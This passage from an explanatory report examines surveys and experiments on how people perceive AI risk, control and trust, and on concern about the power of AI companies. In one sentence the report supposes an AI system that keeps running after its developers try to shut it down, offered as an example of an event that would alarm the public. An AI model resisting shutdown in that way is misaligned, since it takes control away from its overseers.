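Slovic and colleagues replied that individual ratings contain careless mistakes that cancel out in an average, and that people use rating scales differently. They also noted that a correlation depends on people disagreeing. If everyone in a group dreads nuclear power equally, their dread can't explain why some think it riskier than others do, even if dread is the reason they all think it is risky. To get more disagreement, Gardner and colleagues (1982) surveyed 367 people, including nuclear engineers, carwash attendants and members of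 the Sierra Club, an environmental group. They found many of the same relationships among individuals that the earlier studies had found among hazards.

These replies explain why the individual correlations might be too low, but mixing environmentalists with nuclear engineers probably makes the correlations higher than they would be in the general population. The averages are good evidence about which technologies people will resist, but weaker evidence about which people will resist them. So the public may object more to AI systems that leave people little control, even if the individuals who feel the least control don't object the most. That would fit the 2021 survey in which people with a more external locus of control were less uneasy about AI being in charge.

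### Where AI falls on the scales

Surveys about AI cover many of the same characteristics with different questions, so they can place AI only roughly. AI in general falls toward the bad end for voluntariness and control, since most Americans told Pew that they had little or no control over it. It also rates poorly on how well people understand it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of attitudes to AI, found that people consistently trust AI less when they can't see how it reaches its results.

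People have been more divided over whether they dread AI. In a US survey that Zhang and Dafoe published in 2019, 34% thought that high-level AI might be harmful and 12% feared a catastrophe. A much larger share told Quinnipiac in 2026 that they were concerned about human survival, which suggests that dread has grown, although the questions were different. Unlike nuclear power, AI is also very familiar, at least in the form of chatbots.

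People probably see the risks of different uses of AI very differently. The clerk's chatbot is voluntary and easy to stop using, so its risk is closer to that of a home appliance than a reactor. The bank's software is involuntary and hard to understand, but people don't expect it to kill thousands. The models that laboratories plan to build next are most like nuclear power, because people have no say in them, don't know what they will be able to do and can imagine them causing a disaster. If dread affects attitudes to AI as it does to other hazards, people will want the strictest rules for these models even if they like their chatbots.

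People may also judge AI by what it resembles. Slovic and colleagues report that Johnson and Tversky found people considered homicide similar to war and terrorism, although its ratings on the risk characteristics were very different. Johnson and Tversky suggested that the similarity between nuclear power and nuclear war might explain much of the debate about reactors. The truck driver who mentioned the *Terminator* films when a reporter asked him about AI may have been making a similar connection.

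An accident can change these views even if it hurts few people. Slovic and colleagues asked 21 women to rate ten imaginary accidents. They thought accidents that killed more people caused more suffering, but how much an accident would worry them depended on what it revealed. People learn nothing new about buses when one skids on ice, whereas a crash caused by badly designed steering in a new car is a warning about every car of that model. In a second study, 78 students rated how strongly a small accident would act as a warning for each of 30 hazards. The ratings were highest for hazards that scored high on dread and unknown, and they correlated 0.94 with how serious the students thought the accident was. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in the United States caused no immediate deaths, but it led to stricter regulation and to reactors running less.

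A chatbot that gets a customer's balance wrong is like the bus on ice. An AI system that kept running after its developers tried to shut it down could alarm people even if it did no damage, because it would suggest that the developers were not in control.

### Where control over AI matters most

Biały and colleagues reviewed studies published between 2011 and 2025, nearly 60% of which were surveys. They found that keeping humans in control and accountable was consistently one of the most important influences on attitudes to AI, particularly for self-driving vehicles, healthcare and public administration. It mattered less for routine tasks. They did not rank the domains numerically, because the studies used different questions in different countries.

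In surveys in the United States, the United Kingdom and ten EU countries, about half of the respondents were uncomfortable with riding in a self-driving car or driving alongside one, and about 30% were comfortable (Tennant, 2021). The main reasons for discomfort were reluctance to give up control and doubts about reliability. A passenger can control her use of the car by refusing to get in, but a driver in the next lane has no such option.

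In a German experiment on public administration, Starke and Lünich (2020) found that people considered AI less legitimate than human decision-makers, but the gap was smaller when AI supported officials than when it replaced them. People consistently saw decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. Aoki (2020) found that people in Japan trusted a government chatbot less when it gave parents support than when it answered questions about sorting waste.

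In a US experiment, Lee (2018) found that people thought an algorithm was as fair as a human manager at assigning and scheduling work, but less fair at hiring and evaluating people. Workers don't control the decision in any of these cases, so a lack of control can't explain the difference by itself. Participants thought algorithms lacked the intuition to judge people and found it dehumanizing to be evaluated by a machine.

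In a 2018 Pew survey, 68% of the Americans surveyed found it unacceptable to give people a personal finance score based on many types of consumer data, and 56% found it unacceptable to use software to assess the risk of prisoners up for parole. The consequences are arguably worse in a parole case, but most respondents were more likely to apply for a loan than for parole, which may be why more of them objected to the score.

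Surveillance is a better test of whether people reject AI they didn't choose, because drivers can't opt out of cameras that read license plates, whatever the cameras are used for. Boudreaux and colleagues (2024) found that nearly 80% of Americans supported using such cameras to track a vehicle suspected of involvement in a crime, while fewer than 30% supported using them to identify the owners of vehicles at voting locations. People evidently accept some imposed AI, depending on its purpose. Some of those who supported tracking suspects' vehicles may also have assumed that the police would be tracking someone else.

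People don't always prefer human control over weapons. In a 2015 international online survey, 71% of respondents preferred their country to fight with remotely operated weapons rather than autonomous ones. But Arai and Matsumoto (2024) found no significant preference for remote control among people in Japan.

Most of this evidence is about control by humans in general, not by the people AI affects. A US study of medical diagnosis by Juravle and colleagues (2020) came closer to testing personal control. Participants trusted AI less than doctors, especially for serious diseases, and telling them that the AI was better at diagnosis didn't help. Their trust in the AI rose sharply when they could choose between it and a human doctor. According to Biały and colleagues, the researchers thought choosing made people feel more in control. But the researchers also nudged participants heavily toward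 the AI, which may explain some of the increase.

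## How trust stands in for control

A person who can't check or refuse a technology may still be comfortable with it if she trusts whoever runs it, as the clerk trusts the bank when she hands over her payslips. People rely on this kind of trust all the time, such as when they board a plane without inspecting it.

If trust could fully stand in for control, people could accept AI while having very little control over it. So far, it seems to do so only in part. In a British experiment, reading about government AI that did its job well made people trust the government more, but also strengthened their feeling that they were losing control.

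### What people base trust on

The idea of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable comes from a widely cited 1995 paper on organizations by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman. In their definition, a person who trusts another party also expects it to do something that matters to that person.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman argued that trust has three grounds. *Ability* is whether the other party can do the job, *benevolence* is whether it means well by the person who depends on it, and *integrity* is whether it keeps to principles that person finds acceptable. The clerk may think the bank predicts defaults well (ability) and applies its rules to everyone alike (integrity), but doubt that it cares what happens to her without a car (benevolence).

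People also differ in how readily they trust others. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman expected this general readiness to matter most before a person has learned much about the other party. Integrity matters early on because people can judge it from a reputation, but benevolence takes longer to judge because it shows only in dealings between the two parties. Someone may have banked with the same firm for years but dealt with an AI laboratory only through its chatbot.

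Trust is a willingness to take a risk, and a person acts on it when their trust is greater than the risk they perceive. In a 2007 article, the same three researchers explained that when a risk is too great for the trust available, a control can lower the risk enough for the person to take it. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, the clerk's trust in the bank is 4 and she rates the risk that its software will treat her unfairly at 6. She won't apply. If the bank promised a human review of every refusal and she then rated the risk at 3, she would apply, although she trusted the bank no more than before. She would also apply without the promise of a review if the bank raised her trust to 7.

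Control and trust can replace each other up to a point, but Mayer, Davis and Schoorman warned that strict controls can keep trust from growing. If a law forces the bank to review every refusal, the clerk never finds out whether the bank would have done so anyway.

### Trust in place of knowledge

In a 2000 study, the psychologists Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich asked people how much they knew about various potentially hazardous technologies and activities, how risky and how beneficial they thought each was, and how much they trusted the authorities responsible for it. For hazards that people knew little about, more trust went with lower perceived risk and higher perceived benefit. For hazards they knew well, trust had no significant relationship with either.

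Siegrist and Cvetkovich concluded that people rely on trust when they lack the knowledge to judge a hazard themselves. It is much easier to judge whether a regulator is trustworthy than whether a reactor is safe. On this account, the clerk's trust in the chatbot's maker should have little effect on her opinion of the chatbot, because she has seen hundreds of its letters and knows what it gets wrong. Her opinion of the bank's screening system should depend mostly on what she thinks of the bank.

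Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Beyond the machine*, apply the same idea to AI. They suggest that people who don't know how an AI system works use their trust in the institutions around it as a shortcut. In November 2024 they surveyed 1,040 people in the United Kingdom and 2,195 in Japan, asking them to rate their trust in AI from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The average was 2.48 in the UK and 3.41 in Japan.

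In both countries, people who trusted the government, university scientists and other people more also tended to trust AI more, even after the researchers accounted for age, education, political views, fear of AI and optimism about it. The researchers estimated that a Japanese respondent who gave all three the highest rating would trust AI about 3 points more than one who gave all three the lowest. In the UK, the difference was about 1.8 points. Few people gave ratings near the top, though. Average trust in the government was only 2.85 in the UK and 3.36 in Japan, so it could do little to raise trust in AI. Average trust in university scientists was higher, at 4.76 in the UK and 4.19 in Japan.

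Respondents who agreed with "I know how AI technology can help me" tended to trust AI more. In the UK, this link nearly disappeared once Pickering and colleagues accounted for optimism about AI, which suggests that knowing what AI can do raises trust mainly by making people more hopeful about it. They did not report whether trust in institutions mattered more for people who knew less about AI, which would have directly tested whether people use that trust as a shortcut when they lack knowledge.

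It is also uncertain whether trust leads to acceptance or acceptance leads to trust. In a 2005 study of genetically modified food in Britain, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon found that people's trust in regulators seemed to follow from how acceptable they thought the food was, more than the other way around. The same could happen with AI. People may judge those in charge of AI by whether they enjoy using it or hate it. If so, a government that improved its reputation for overseeing AI would win over fewer people than the correlations suggest.

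### Leaning on a strong institution

People can rely on others because they lack control, as well as because they lack knowledge. According to the theory of *compensatory control*, people need to feel the world is orderly, and when they can't control their own lives, they put more faith in something powerful outside themselves, such as a government or a god.

Aaron Kay and colleagues tested this idea in 2008. They lowered some people's sense of personal control, for example by having them recall an event they could not influence, and those people reported a stronger belief in a God who controls events. In another experiment, lowering people's sense of control made them more inclined to defend their country's political system. Casting doubt on outside systems, in turn, made people overestimate their own control. In data from 67 countries, lower personal control also went with more support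 for government control.

In 2018 Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues, including Kay, repeated the experiment on belief in God with 829 people in the United States and the Netherlands, and found that changing people's sense of control had no effect. Americans who generally felt less in control did believe more strongly in a controlling God, but this was not true of the Dutch. Researchers therefore can't count on producing the effect in a single session, though there may be a lasting link between feeling less in control and believing in such a God in some countries. The replication did not test support for governments.

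The theory suggests that people who feel powerless over AI will want a strong authority in charge of it. It might also explain why, in the 2021 survey, people with a more external locus of control were less uneasy about AI managing things, if they saw the AI itself as a strong outside force. But for an authority to make up for a lack of control, people have to believe that it is strong and means well. The 39% of Americans who told AP-NORC that neither party could be trusted to handle AI well have no obvious authority of this kind.

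### When a government delegates to AI

An authority that people trust may hand its decisions to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Alexander Wuttke, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr analyze this with *principal-agent theory*, which is about the problems that arise when one party (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent). For example, a homeowner who hires a builder can't watch all the work, knows less about building than the builder, and may want different things. In a democracy, citizens are the principals and the government is their agent, which in turn delegates to officials and now to AI systems.

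AI systems have no interests of their own and don't shirk, but their decisions can still differ from what the government wanted because the training data were biased or the developers specified the goal badly. Officials also find it hard to monitor software whose reasoning they can't follow. Standard principal-agent theory assumes that the principal, here the government, can set the terms of the contract, but governments often have to take what a vendor offers. Principals want capable agents, but the more an agent's abilities exceed their own, the less able they are to supervise it.

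Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr derive three problems from this:

- *Assessability*: whether anyone can understand how the AI reaches its decisions.
- *Dependency*: whether the government could take the task back after its experienced staff have left.
- *Contestability*: whether a person can effectively challenge a decision.

Contestability is the closest to what the clerk lacks at the bank, while the other two concern the government's own control over its software. The researchers predicted a "failure by success", in which governments would use more AI because it saved time and money, and the public would then notice these problems and turn against it.

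To test how people react, the researchers recruited a UK sample through the online platform Prolific, matched to the population by sex, age and political affiliation. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. The 1,198 people in the analysis each read three short descriptions of how the state might handle tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions, one on each topic. Each description was randomly chosen from five versions.

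In the human version of the tax text, officials check returns by hand, slowly and with occasional mistakes. In the benefits version, an AI checks every return in seconds, catches misplaced decimal points, speeds up refunds and saves money. The other three versions repeat these benefits, and each adds a problem. In the dependency version, the tax office has laid off many of its auditors, and nobody left can work out why the AI makes errors with self-employed people's returns. In the contestability version, officials rubber-stamp the AI's assessments, the AI also handles the first review of any objection, and citizens have to sue before a human looks at their case. In the assessability version, the manufacturer refuses to disclose how the AI works, the AI gives no reasons, and critics suspect that it favors the wealthy.

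After each text, participants answered four questions on a scale from 1 to 7. Two were about trust, asking whether they could trust the government to act in citizens' best interests and to make "quick and good decisions". The other two were about lost control, asking whether the country was losing control over important government decisions and whether "anonymous forces" made the decisions that affected their lives. Participants also said whether the state should use more AI, less, or about the same amount. The table shows the average results across the three topics.

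| Version | Trust in government | Feeling of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits and poor contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits and poor assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

The benefits raised trust by half a point, as the researchers had predicted. They also raised the feeling of lost control by about a third of a point, which the researchers had not predicted either way. When people read about any of the three problems after reading about all the benefits, their trust fell to about half a point below the level for human officials. Their feeling of lost control rose by more than a point, over three times as much as with the benefits alone.

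The results were weaker for welfare. The dependency and contestability texts lowered trust by only 0.24 and 0.20 points, and neither drop was statistically significant. The increase in perceived loss of control from the benefits text was also only borderline significant. One reason may be that trust had less room to fall, because the human version for welfare produced the lowest trust of the three human versions. In it, applicants wait four to six weeks and some suffer hardship because of the delay.

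Between 66% and 71% of people who read about one of the problems wanted the state to use less AI. Of those who read only about the benefits, 23% wanted more AI, considerably fewer than among those who read about human officials. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the benefits version mostly satisfied the demand for AI. That is plausible, but the question asked whether the "current level" was right, so some people may have answered about the imaginary tax office and others about the real one.

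The researchers suggest that a description of AI doing its job well makes people feel less in control because they find AI's impersonal nature alien. Their pretest, with 301 other participants, points to a more specific reason, which is that people evidently worked out some of the drawbacks for themselves. Reading the benefits text alone made people agree more, by 0.81 of a point, that the government could no longer function effectively without AI. It also made them somewhat more likely to say that government decisions were hard to scrutinize.

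### How far to trust the experiment

The effects may be overstated, because the texts participants read overlap with the questions they answered. The contestability version of the tax text refers to decisions made by "an anonymous machine", and participants then rated a statement about "anonymous forces". The benefits text emphasizes speed, and one of the two trust questions was partly about quick decisions. Participants who simply took in what the text said would have answered in the predicted direction.

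The texts describing problems were also strongly worded. They describe systems that have already failed, with lost expertise or uncorrected mistakes, and the tax text on contestability ends by calling the result a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". Most people would think less of a government that ran its tax office that way, with or without AI. To isolate the effect of AI, the experiment would have needed a version in which human officials were equally unaccountable.

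The experiment also provides little evidence about which of the three problems matters most, because in the pretest each text raised concerns about all of them. For example, people who had read the contestability text agreed almost as strongly as those who had read the assessability text that government decisions were hard to scrutinize. The three texts may therefore have had similar results because people took the same message from each, that nobody was in charge.

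In a survey that took about six and a half minutes, people imagined a system, answered at once and moved on to the next text. Real taxpayers might get used to the AI, forget about it after a quick refund, or become angrier after a wrong bill. The "failure by success" prediction is about changes over years, so comparing groups who read different texts on the same day can't confirm it.

The rise in lost control after the benefits text is harder to attribute to wording, because that text is entirely positive and mentions no layoffs, errors or secrecy. The result suggests that better performance can win a government some trust without making people feel more in control. This partly fits compensatory control, since people trusted the state more while feeling less in control. But they may just have liked the idea of faster refunds, and when the text made the state look weak, trust and the feeling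 of lost control moved in opposite directions.

### Accepting AI without much trust

Under the risk threshold described by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, people can accept something they hardly trust if the risk looks small or the benefit large. Kreps, George and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*, looked for this pattern in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. They showed 1,008 Americans descriptions of hypothetical uses of AI in cars, armed drones, surgery, police surveillance and social media moderation. They also varied how independently the AI acted, how often it was right, and who regulated it. For each description, people rated whether they supported the use of AI and whether they trusted it.

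Support was higher than trust in all five areas, especially police surveillance. Kreps and colleagues call this a "trust paradox", but the gap was small, about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.2 of a point on the original five-point scale. A gap that size would result if one person in five rated support a point higher than trust and the rest rated them the same. Average trust was near the middle of the scale, so the typical respondent was lukewarm about these uses and didn't reject them.

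Accuracy mattered most, with support about 0.4 of a point higher for a system that was right 99% of the time than for one that was right 85% of the time. Support and trust were both slightly lower when the AI acted with no human oversight, while a system that could switch between human and machine control did as well as a fully manual one. It made no difference whether government agencies, companies or users regulated the AI.

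In a second experiment, Kreps and colleagues tested five possible reasons why people support AI they don't fully trust. Four appeared to matter: fear of missing out, belief that the benefits outweigh the risks, belief that AI can do the work efficiently in place of people, and confidence that safeguards will improve. The fifth, transparency, did not. But the four reasons affected trust in much the same way as support, so they can't explain why support was higher than trust. Kreps and colleagues also note that the experiment did not study this gap directly. The survey dates from 2022, when most respondents had never used a chatbot. Later studies have looked at users who rely on AI tools they distrust.

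In a national survey in China, *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) did not find that people who trust AI see fewer risks in it, which would be expected if trust worked mainly by calming their fears. Interviewers visited households in 31 provinces between October 2024 and February 2025. The main analysis covers 6,617 of the 10,294 valid responses, leaving out people who answered "do not know" to key questions. The study separates a general readiness to rely on automated technology, which it calls a trusting stance, from beliefs about whether such technology is competent, benevolent and honest.

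Among the Chinese public, people with a more trusting stance saw slightly more benefits in AI and also slightly more risks. Believing that AI was competent or had integrity went with seeing more benefits but had no clear relationship with perceived risks. Only the belief that AI means well, or benevolence, went with seeing fewer risks, and that was the strongest link between trust and risk. But benevolence got the lowest average rating of the four trust measures, 4.12 out of 7, while competence got the highest, 4.69.

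The study calls this combination of openness and caution "vigilant trust". Trusting people may pay more attention to AI and so notice more of both its advantages and its dangers. This interpretation is reasonable, but the survey did not measure vigilance directly, and the links with trusting stance were weak. The analysis also left out more than a third of respondents because they answered "do not know". These respondents probably know the least about AI, so by Siegrist and Cvetkovich's account they should rely on trust the most.

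*Beyond Risk Reduction* also asked people how acceptable they found eleven uses of AI. Average ratings ranged from 3.96 out of 7 for virtual companions to 5.66 for household robots. People who saw more benefits were considerably more accepting. Those who saw more risks were also slightly more accepting, though not for the least familiar uses. The study offers several explanations for this link between perceived risk and acceptance. One is that people in China may regard risk as a normal part of technological progress. Another is that people may feel safe enough to tolerate risks when they believe the government has AI under control, in which case trust in an institution would be standing in for control. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

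### Control over one's own technology

*User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries* (Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people who feel more in control of the technology they use trust AI more, which the studies so far did not. It used a 2024 survey of 11,259 people who all used some kind of smart technology every day, such as a chatbot, a voice assistant or a robot vacuum cleaner. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted AI in general, companies that develop AI, and social media giants.

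The survey measured *autonomy*, the feeling of acting by one's own choice, partly by asking whether new technologies pushed people into doing things against their wishes. Agreement lowered the autonomy score. It measured *relatedness*, the feeling of connection with others, partly by asking whether new technologies had helped people feel close to those who matter to them. The last two columns of the table show how many standard deviations trust in AI changes when autonomy or relatedness rises by one standard deviation, after accounting for other factors. An asterisk marks a link that is statistically distinguishable from zero.

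| Country | Trust in AI | Trust in AI developers | Trust in social media giants | Autonomy and trust in AI | Relatedness and trust in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 3.45 | 3.64 | 3.10 | −0.02 | 0.30* |
| Brazil | 4.55 | 4.59 | 4.03 | −0.02 | 0.26* |
| Finland | 3.37 | 3.21 | 2.86 | 0.10* | 0.24* |
| France | 3.19 | 3.15 | 2.74 | −0.02 | 0.27* |
| Germany | 3.14 | 3.06 | 2.46 | 0.06 | 0.32* |
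| Ireland | 3.01 | 2.97 | 2.45 | 0.24* | 0.33* |
| Italy | 3.28 | 3.16 | 2.73 | −0.04 | 0.19* |
| Japan | 3.81 | 3.93 | 3.45 | −0.03 | 0.27* |
| Poland | 3.22 | 3.16 | 2.86 | 0.11* | 0.40* |
| Portugal | 3.79 | 3.84 | 3.32 | 0.04 | 0.22* |
| South Africa | 4.45 | 4.37 | 3.76 | −0.09* | 0.31* |
| United States | 3.42 | 3.44 | 3.02 | 0.05 | 0.32* |

Average trust in AI was above the midpoint of 4 only in Brazil and South Africa. In every country, it differed by less than 0.2 points from average trust in the companies that develop AI, and people trusted social media companies less than either. People may not separate AI from its makers, or they may know too little about either to rate them differently.

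Autonomy was positively linked to trust in AI in only three of the twelve countries, and negatively linked in South Africa, while relatedness was positively linked to trust in all twelve. Cvetkovic and colleagues suggest that people may willingly give up some control because overseeing every decision that algorithms make for them would be exhausting. If so, trust would be replacing control.

The wording of the questions may also have affected the results. Some people tend to give high ratings to any statement. This would raise their scores for both relatedness and trust but lower their scores for autonomy, at least on statements like the one about doing unwanted things. It could therefore make relatedness look more important than it is and hide a real link with autonomy. Tampere University's press release about the study, *Relatedness and positive attitudes drive trust in AI and its developers*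 (2026), quotes Cvetkovic as saying that trust depends strongly on "whether people feel socially and psychologically supported when using AI". But the example question was about new technologies in general and closeness to other people, not support from AI.

The autonomy questions also concern people's control over their own use of technology. They could show whether the clerk feels that her phone runs her life, but not whether she could contest the bank's decision. The sample leaves out people who use none of these technologies daily, some of whom may avoid them because they dislike having so little control. So the weak results for autonomy don't rule out a link between trust and having a say over AI that others use on people.

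Cvetkovic and colleagues also asked how confident people were that they could learn to use new AI technologies. Confident people trusted AI more in nine of the twelve countries, even after the researchers accounted for how positive people were about AI. Confident people had more trust in the companies that develop AI only in Brazil, Portugal and South Africa, and they did not have more trust in social media giants in any country.

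## Worry about AI power held by a few firms

In the twelve-country study, people rated AI and the companies that develop it almost identically, so their opinion of the companies may strongly affect their opinion of AI. Many people believe the companies have too much power. They could mean that the owners will get most of the money, that the companies make decisions for everybody else, or that nobody will hold the companies responsible when their products do harm.

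The clerk could have any of these worries without the others, and they call for different remedies. A tax on AI profits might pay for her retraining without giving her a say in what Google builds next. A right to sue over the bank's software might get her compensation without changing who makes the profits or the decisions. If a court split a large AI company into three, she could switch between them but would have no more influence over their decisions than before.

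### Who gains the money

Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), which a liberal advocacy group paid for, has the clearest question about money. In June 2026, Ipsos asked 1,533 Americans who had jobs or were loosely attached to the workforce who would benefit from the widespread use of AI at work. In response, 51% said only or mostly business owners and executives, 27% said owners and workers equally, 6% said only or mostly workers, and 14% said nobody. The question covers the owners of every business that uses AI, so the results are weak evidence of what people think about the few companies that develop it.

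People who think AI benefits shareholders are not necessarily against it. Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives* (2026) describes an April survey of 1,000 US adults, in which 72% said AI benefits shareholders, 42% said it benefits communities and 32% said it benefits workers. But 70% also expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years, up from 58% the previous fall. At least 42% must have both said that AI benefits shareholders and expected it to be a net positive for society.

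The public and company leaders disagree about what should happen to the profits from AI. When Just Capital asked for their top three priorities, 63% of the public included reinvesting in the workforce and 57% included lower prices. The 105 corporate leaders surveyed most often chose research and development (72%) and returns to shareholders (54%).

### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran the largest survey on who should make decisions about AI. For this survey, the first Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026), YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between November 1 and December 11, 2025. It drew them from its online panel, aimed for about 1,000 people in most states, and weighted the answers to match the US population.

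Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. That was the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, below state and local government (19%), the federal government (20%), international bodies (20%) and independent experts (43%). With so many respondents, the five-point gap between AI companies and the federal government is very unlikely to be chance, but it is much smaller than the 28-point gap between AI companies and experts. The shares trusting AI companies and the federal government add up to 35%, so at least 65% trusted neither.

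Anthropic chose the questions and published the results alongside its own policy proposals, such as mandatory independent safety testing. It probably didn't bias this question in favor of AI companies, since the answer was unfavorable to them. But the question was about AI companies as a group, and distrust of the industry doesn't necessarily hurt a firm that presents itself as more careful than its rivals.

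Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked a slightly different question in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, a survey by the research organization RAND. They asked 2,000 US adults in the spring of 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat this as having no opinion, but 78% of respondents rated the importance of overseeing the most capable systems at 6 or more out of 10, so some who chose "none of the above" may have been rejecting every option on the list.

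Among people who did choose, more than half picked a partnership, either between several countries or between government and business. This is some evidence that people would like power over AI to be divided. It could also mean that "partnership" sounds more pleasant than "private firms" or "the U.S. Government".

The ranking also depends on which other bodies a survey includes. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, surveyed people in the United States and China about the bodies that might govern AI worldwide. In both countries, people trusted their own government most and the rival's least.

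### Polls about "power"

Many polls ask about power without specifying what kind. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 US adults whether "AI companies and developers are trying to encourage AI's use" for each of four purposes. Of these, 78% said the companies were doing so to "give themselves more power", 78% to replace human workers, 71% to make scientific and medical advances, and 68% to make tasks easier for people. Respondents could say yes to all four, and at least 46% believed the companies wanted both to gain power and to make tasks easier. The question measures what people think the companies' motives are, so someone who assumes that every company wants power might say yes without being very worried about it.

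Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports a June 2026 poll of 1,002 registered voters, in which 52% called Big Tech the greater threat to the country's future and 47% chose big government. In 2019, 35% chose Big Tech and 58% big government. Donald Trump was president both times, so the shift isn't simply a reaction to a new party in the White House. Part of it may come from fewer people declining to choose (about 1% in 2026, compared with 7% in 2019).

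"Big Tech" also includes online shopping and social media, and the question made people choose one even if they saw both as threats or as allied with each other. Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties* (2026) reports a poll for the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, in which 49% of registered voters thought Trump was carrying out a pro-Big Tech agenda in his AI policies.

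The same Fox News poll found that 79% of voters felt they controlled technology, while 20% felt that it controlled them, about the same as nearly 30 years ago. So at least 31% felt in control of technology but still saw Big Tech as the greater threat. That makes sense if they were thinking of control over how they use technology when they answered the first question, and control over its direction when they answered the one about threats.

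The Little Tech Association, which represents about 200 smaller technology companies and wants limits on the power of the largest ones, commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,275 US adults in July 2026. Its founding members, who are also its biggest funders, include Yelp and the start-up investor Y Combinator. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* reports that 71% of respondents said the large technology companies had too much power and 2% said too little. It also reports that 68% supported using existing antitrust laws against them and 3% opposed it. The other 29% took no side, so many people have no firm view on the main legal tool against concentration.

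A poll from a sponsor on the opposite side seems to point the other way, but the two polls don't really contradict each other. NetChoice, a trade association for large technology companies, commissioned a survey of 2,880 likely voters in April. *72% of Americans Want Regulators to Focus on Lowering Prices* (2026) presents the results as evidence that voters see antitrust action against the industry as a distraction. The 72% supported judging antitrust cases by the "Consumer Welfare Standard", which is mainly about prices. A person could want low prices and also think that the largest companies are too powerful.

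An older question comes closest to asking about concentration itself. In September 2023, Vanderbilt University (2023) told about 500 US adults that Amazon, Google, Facebook and Microsoft "dominate" AI, and 75% then said that big tech companies had too much power over it. Republicans and Democrats agreed equally often (76% each). The wording of the introduction may have influenced respondents' answers. Napolitan News Service's *Strong Majority Says AI Gives More Power To Tech Companies Than Users* (2025) reports that 59% of respondents to a different question said AI gives more power to the companies that create it than to the people who use it.

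### Who answers for harm

The Public Record also asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity. Holding AI companies legally liable for harm was the most popular answer, with 47% putting it in their top three, followed by prioritizing safety over growth (44%), independent watchdogs with real power (29%) and slowing development for safety (27%). In a separate question, Anthropic found that 49% wanted the government to play more than a minimal part in liability for harm. Only privacy (56%) and child safety (52%) ranked higher.

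People can want AI companies held liable without objecting to concentration. A court can hold one dominant company liable as easily as fifty small ones, and the dominant one is more likely to be able to pay. If a start-up had built the bank's screening software and then gone bankrupt, the clerk might win her case and collect nothing.

Pollsters sometimes ask about limits on AI profits and liability for job losses in a single question. In a poll described in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, 55% backed a statement that called both for a limit on what tech companies can earn from AI and for making them pay when it eliminates American jobs. A respondent who wanted compensation for laid-off workers but no limit on profits had no good way to answer.

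Companies can be held responsible for harm only if someone enforces the rules, and most people doubt that the government will. In the CBS News poll, 67% said US government policy probably or certainly would not make sure AI is used appropriately. Republicans were almost evenly split, while 80% of Democrats were doubtful.

### General distrust of institutions

People who distrust institutions in general will probably distrust AI companies too, whether there are few or many. If general distrust fully explained distrust of AI companies, confidence in technology companies should be about as low as confidence in other institutions, and the two should rise and fall together.

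Gallup has asked Americans about their confidence in institutions since 1973. In June 2026, it interviewed 1,001 adults by telephone. The table shows the percentage who had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in some of the institutions covered in *June Wave 1* (2026).

| Institution | 2020 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small business | 75% | 65% | 67% |
| The medical system | 51% | 34% | 28% |
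| Banks | 38% | 26% | 28% |
| The presidency | 39% | 26% | 27% |
| Large technology companies | 32% | 26% | 20% |
| Big business | 19% | 14% | 17% |
| Congress | 13% | 8% | 9% |

The 2026 figures fit the general-distrust explanation well. Confidence in large technology companies is slightly higher than in big business and much higher than in Congress, which would have to pass any law to restrain them. The fall since 2020 mostly fits too, since confidence in technology companies fell 12 points, compared with an average of 9 for the 15 other institutions Gallup asked about in both years.

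General distrust of institutions probably explains most of the low confidence in large technology companies, but something specific to them has probably made it worse since 2023. Confidence in them fell by six points over that period, and only confidence in the medical system fell as much. Every other institution moved by three points or less, and most of them went up. Six points is only slightly more than the sampling error on the difference, but the decline has continued for two years in a row. It could be due to AI, but Gallup doesn't ask for reasons, and people may have been thinking of social media, layoffs or the companies' closeness to the president. Republicans had more confidence in the companies than Democrats did (29% against 13%).

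The 50-point gap between small and big business suggests that people care about size. But the gap was already about 40 points in 2007, long before chatbots, and "small business" probably makes people think of a bakery more than an AI start-up. In the Little Tech survey, nearly half of respondents lacked trust in any of the listed institutions that might manage the development of AI, which included small businesses.

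Most people also don't know the AI industry well enough to have a view on how concentrated it is. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) is based on spoken answers to open-ended questions, recorded by 1,087 US adults in spring 2026. Most had little to say about the six companies they were asked about, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, because they couldn't tell them apart. Their views of Grok depended less on the product than on what they already thought of its owner, Elon Musk. Some of the worry about a few firms controlling AI may therefore be worry about the famous people associated with them.

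### Experiments that change who is in charge

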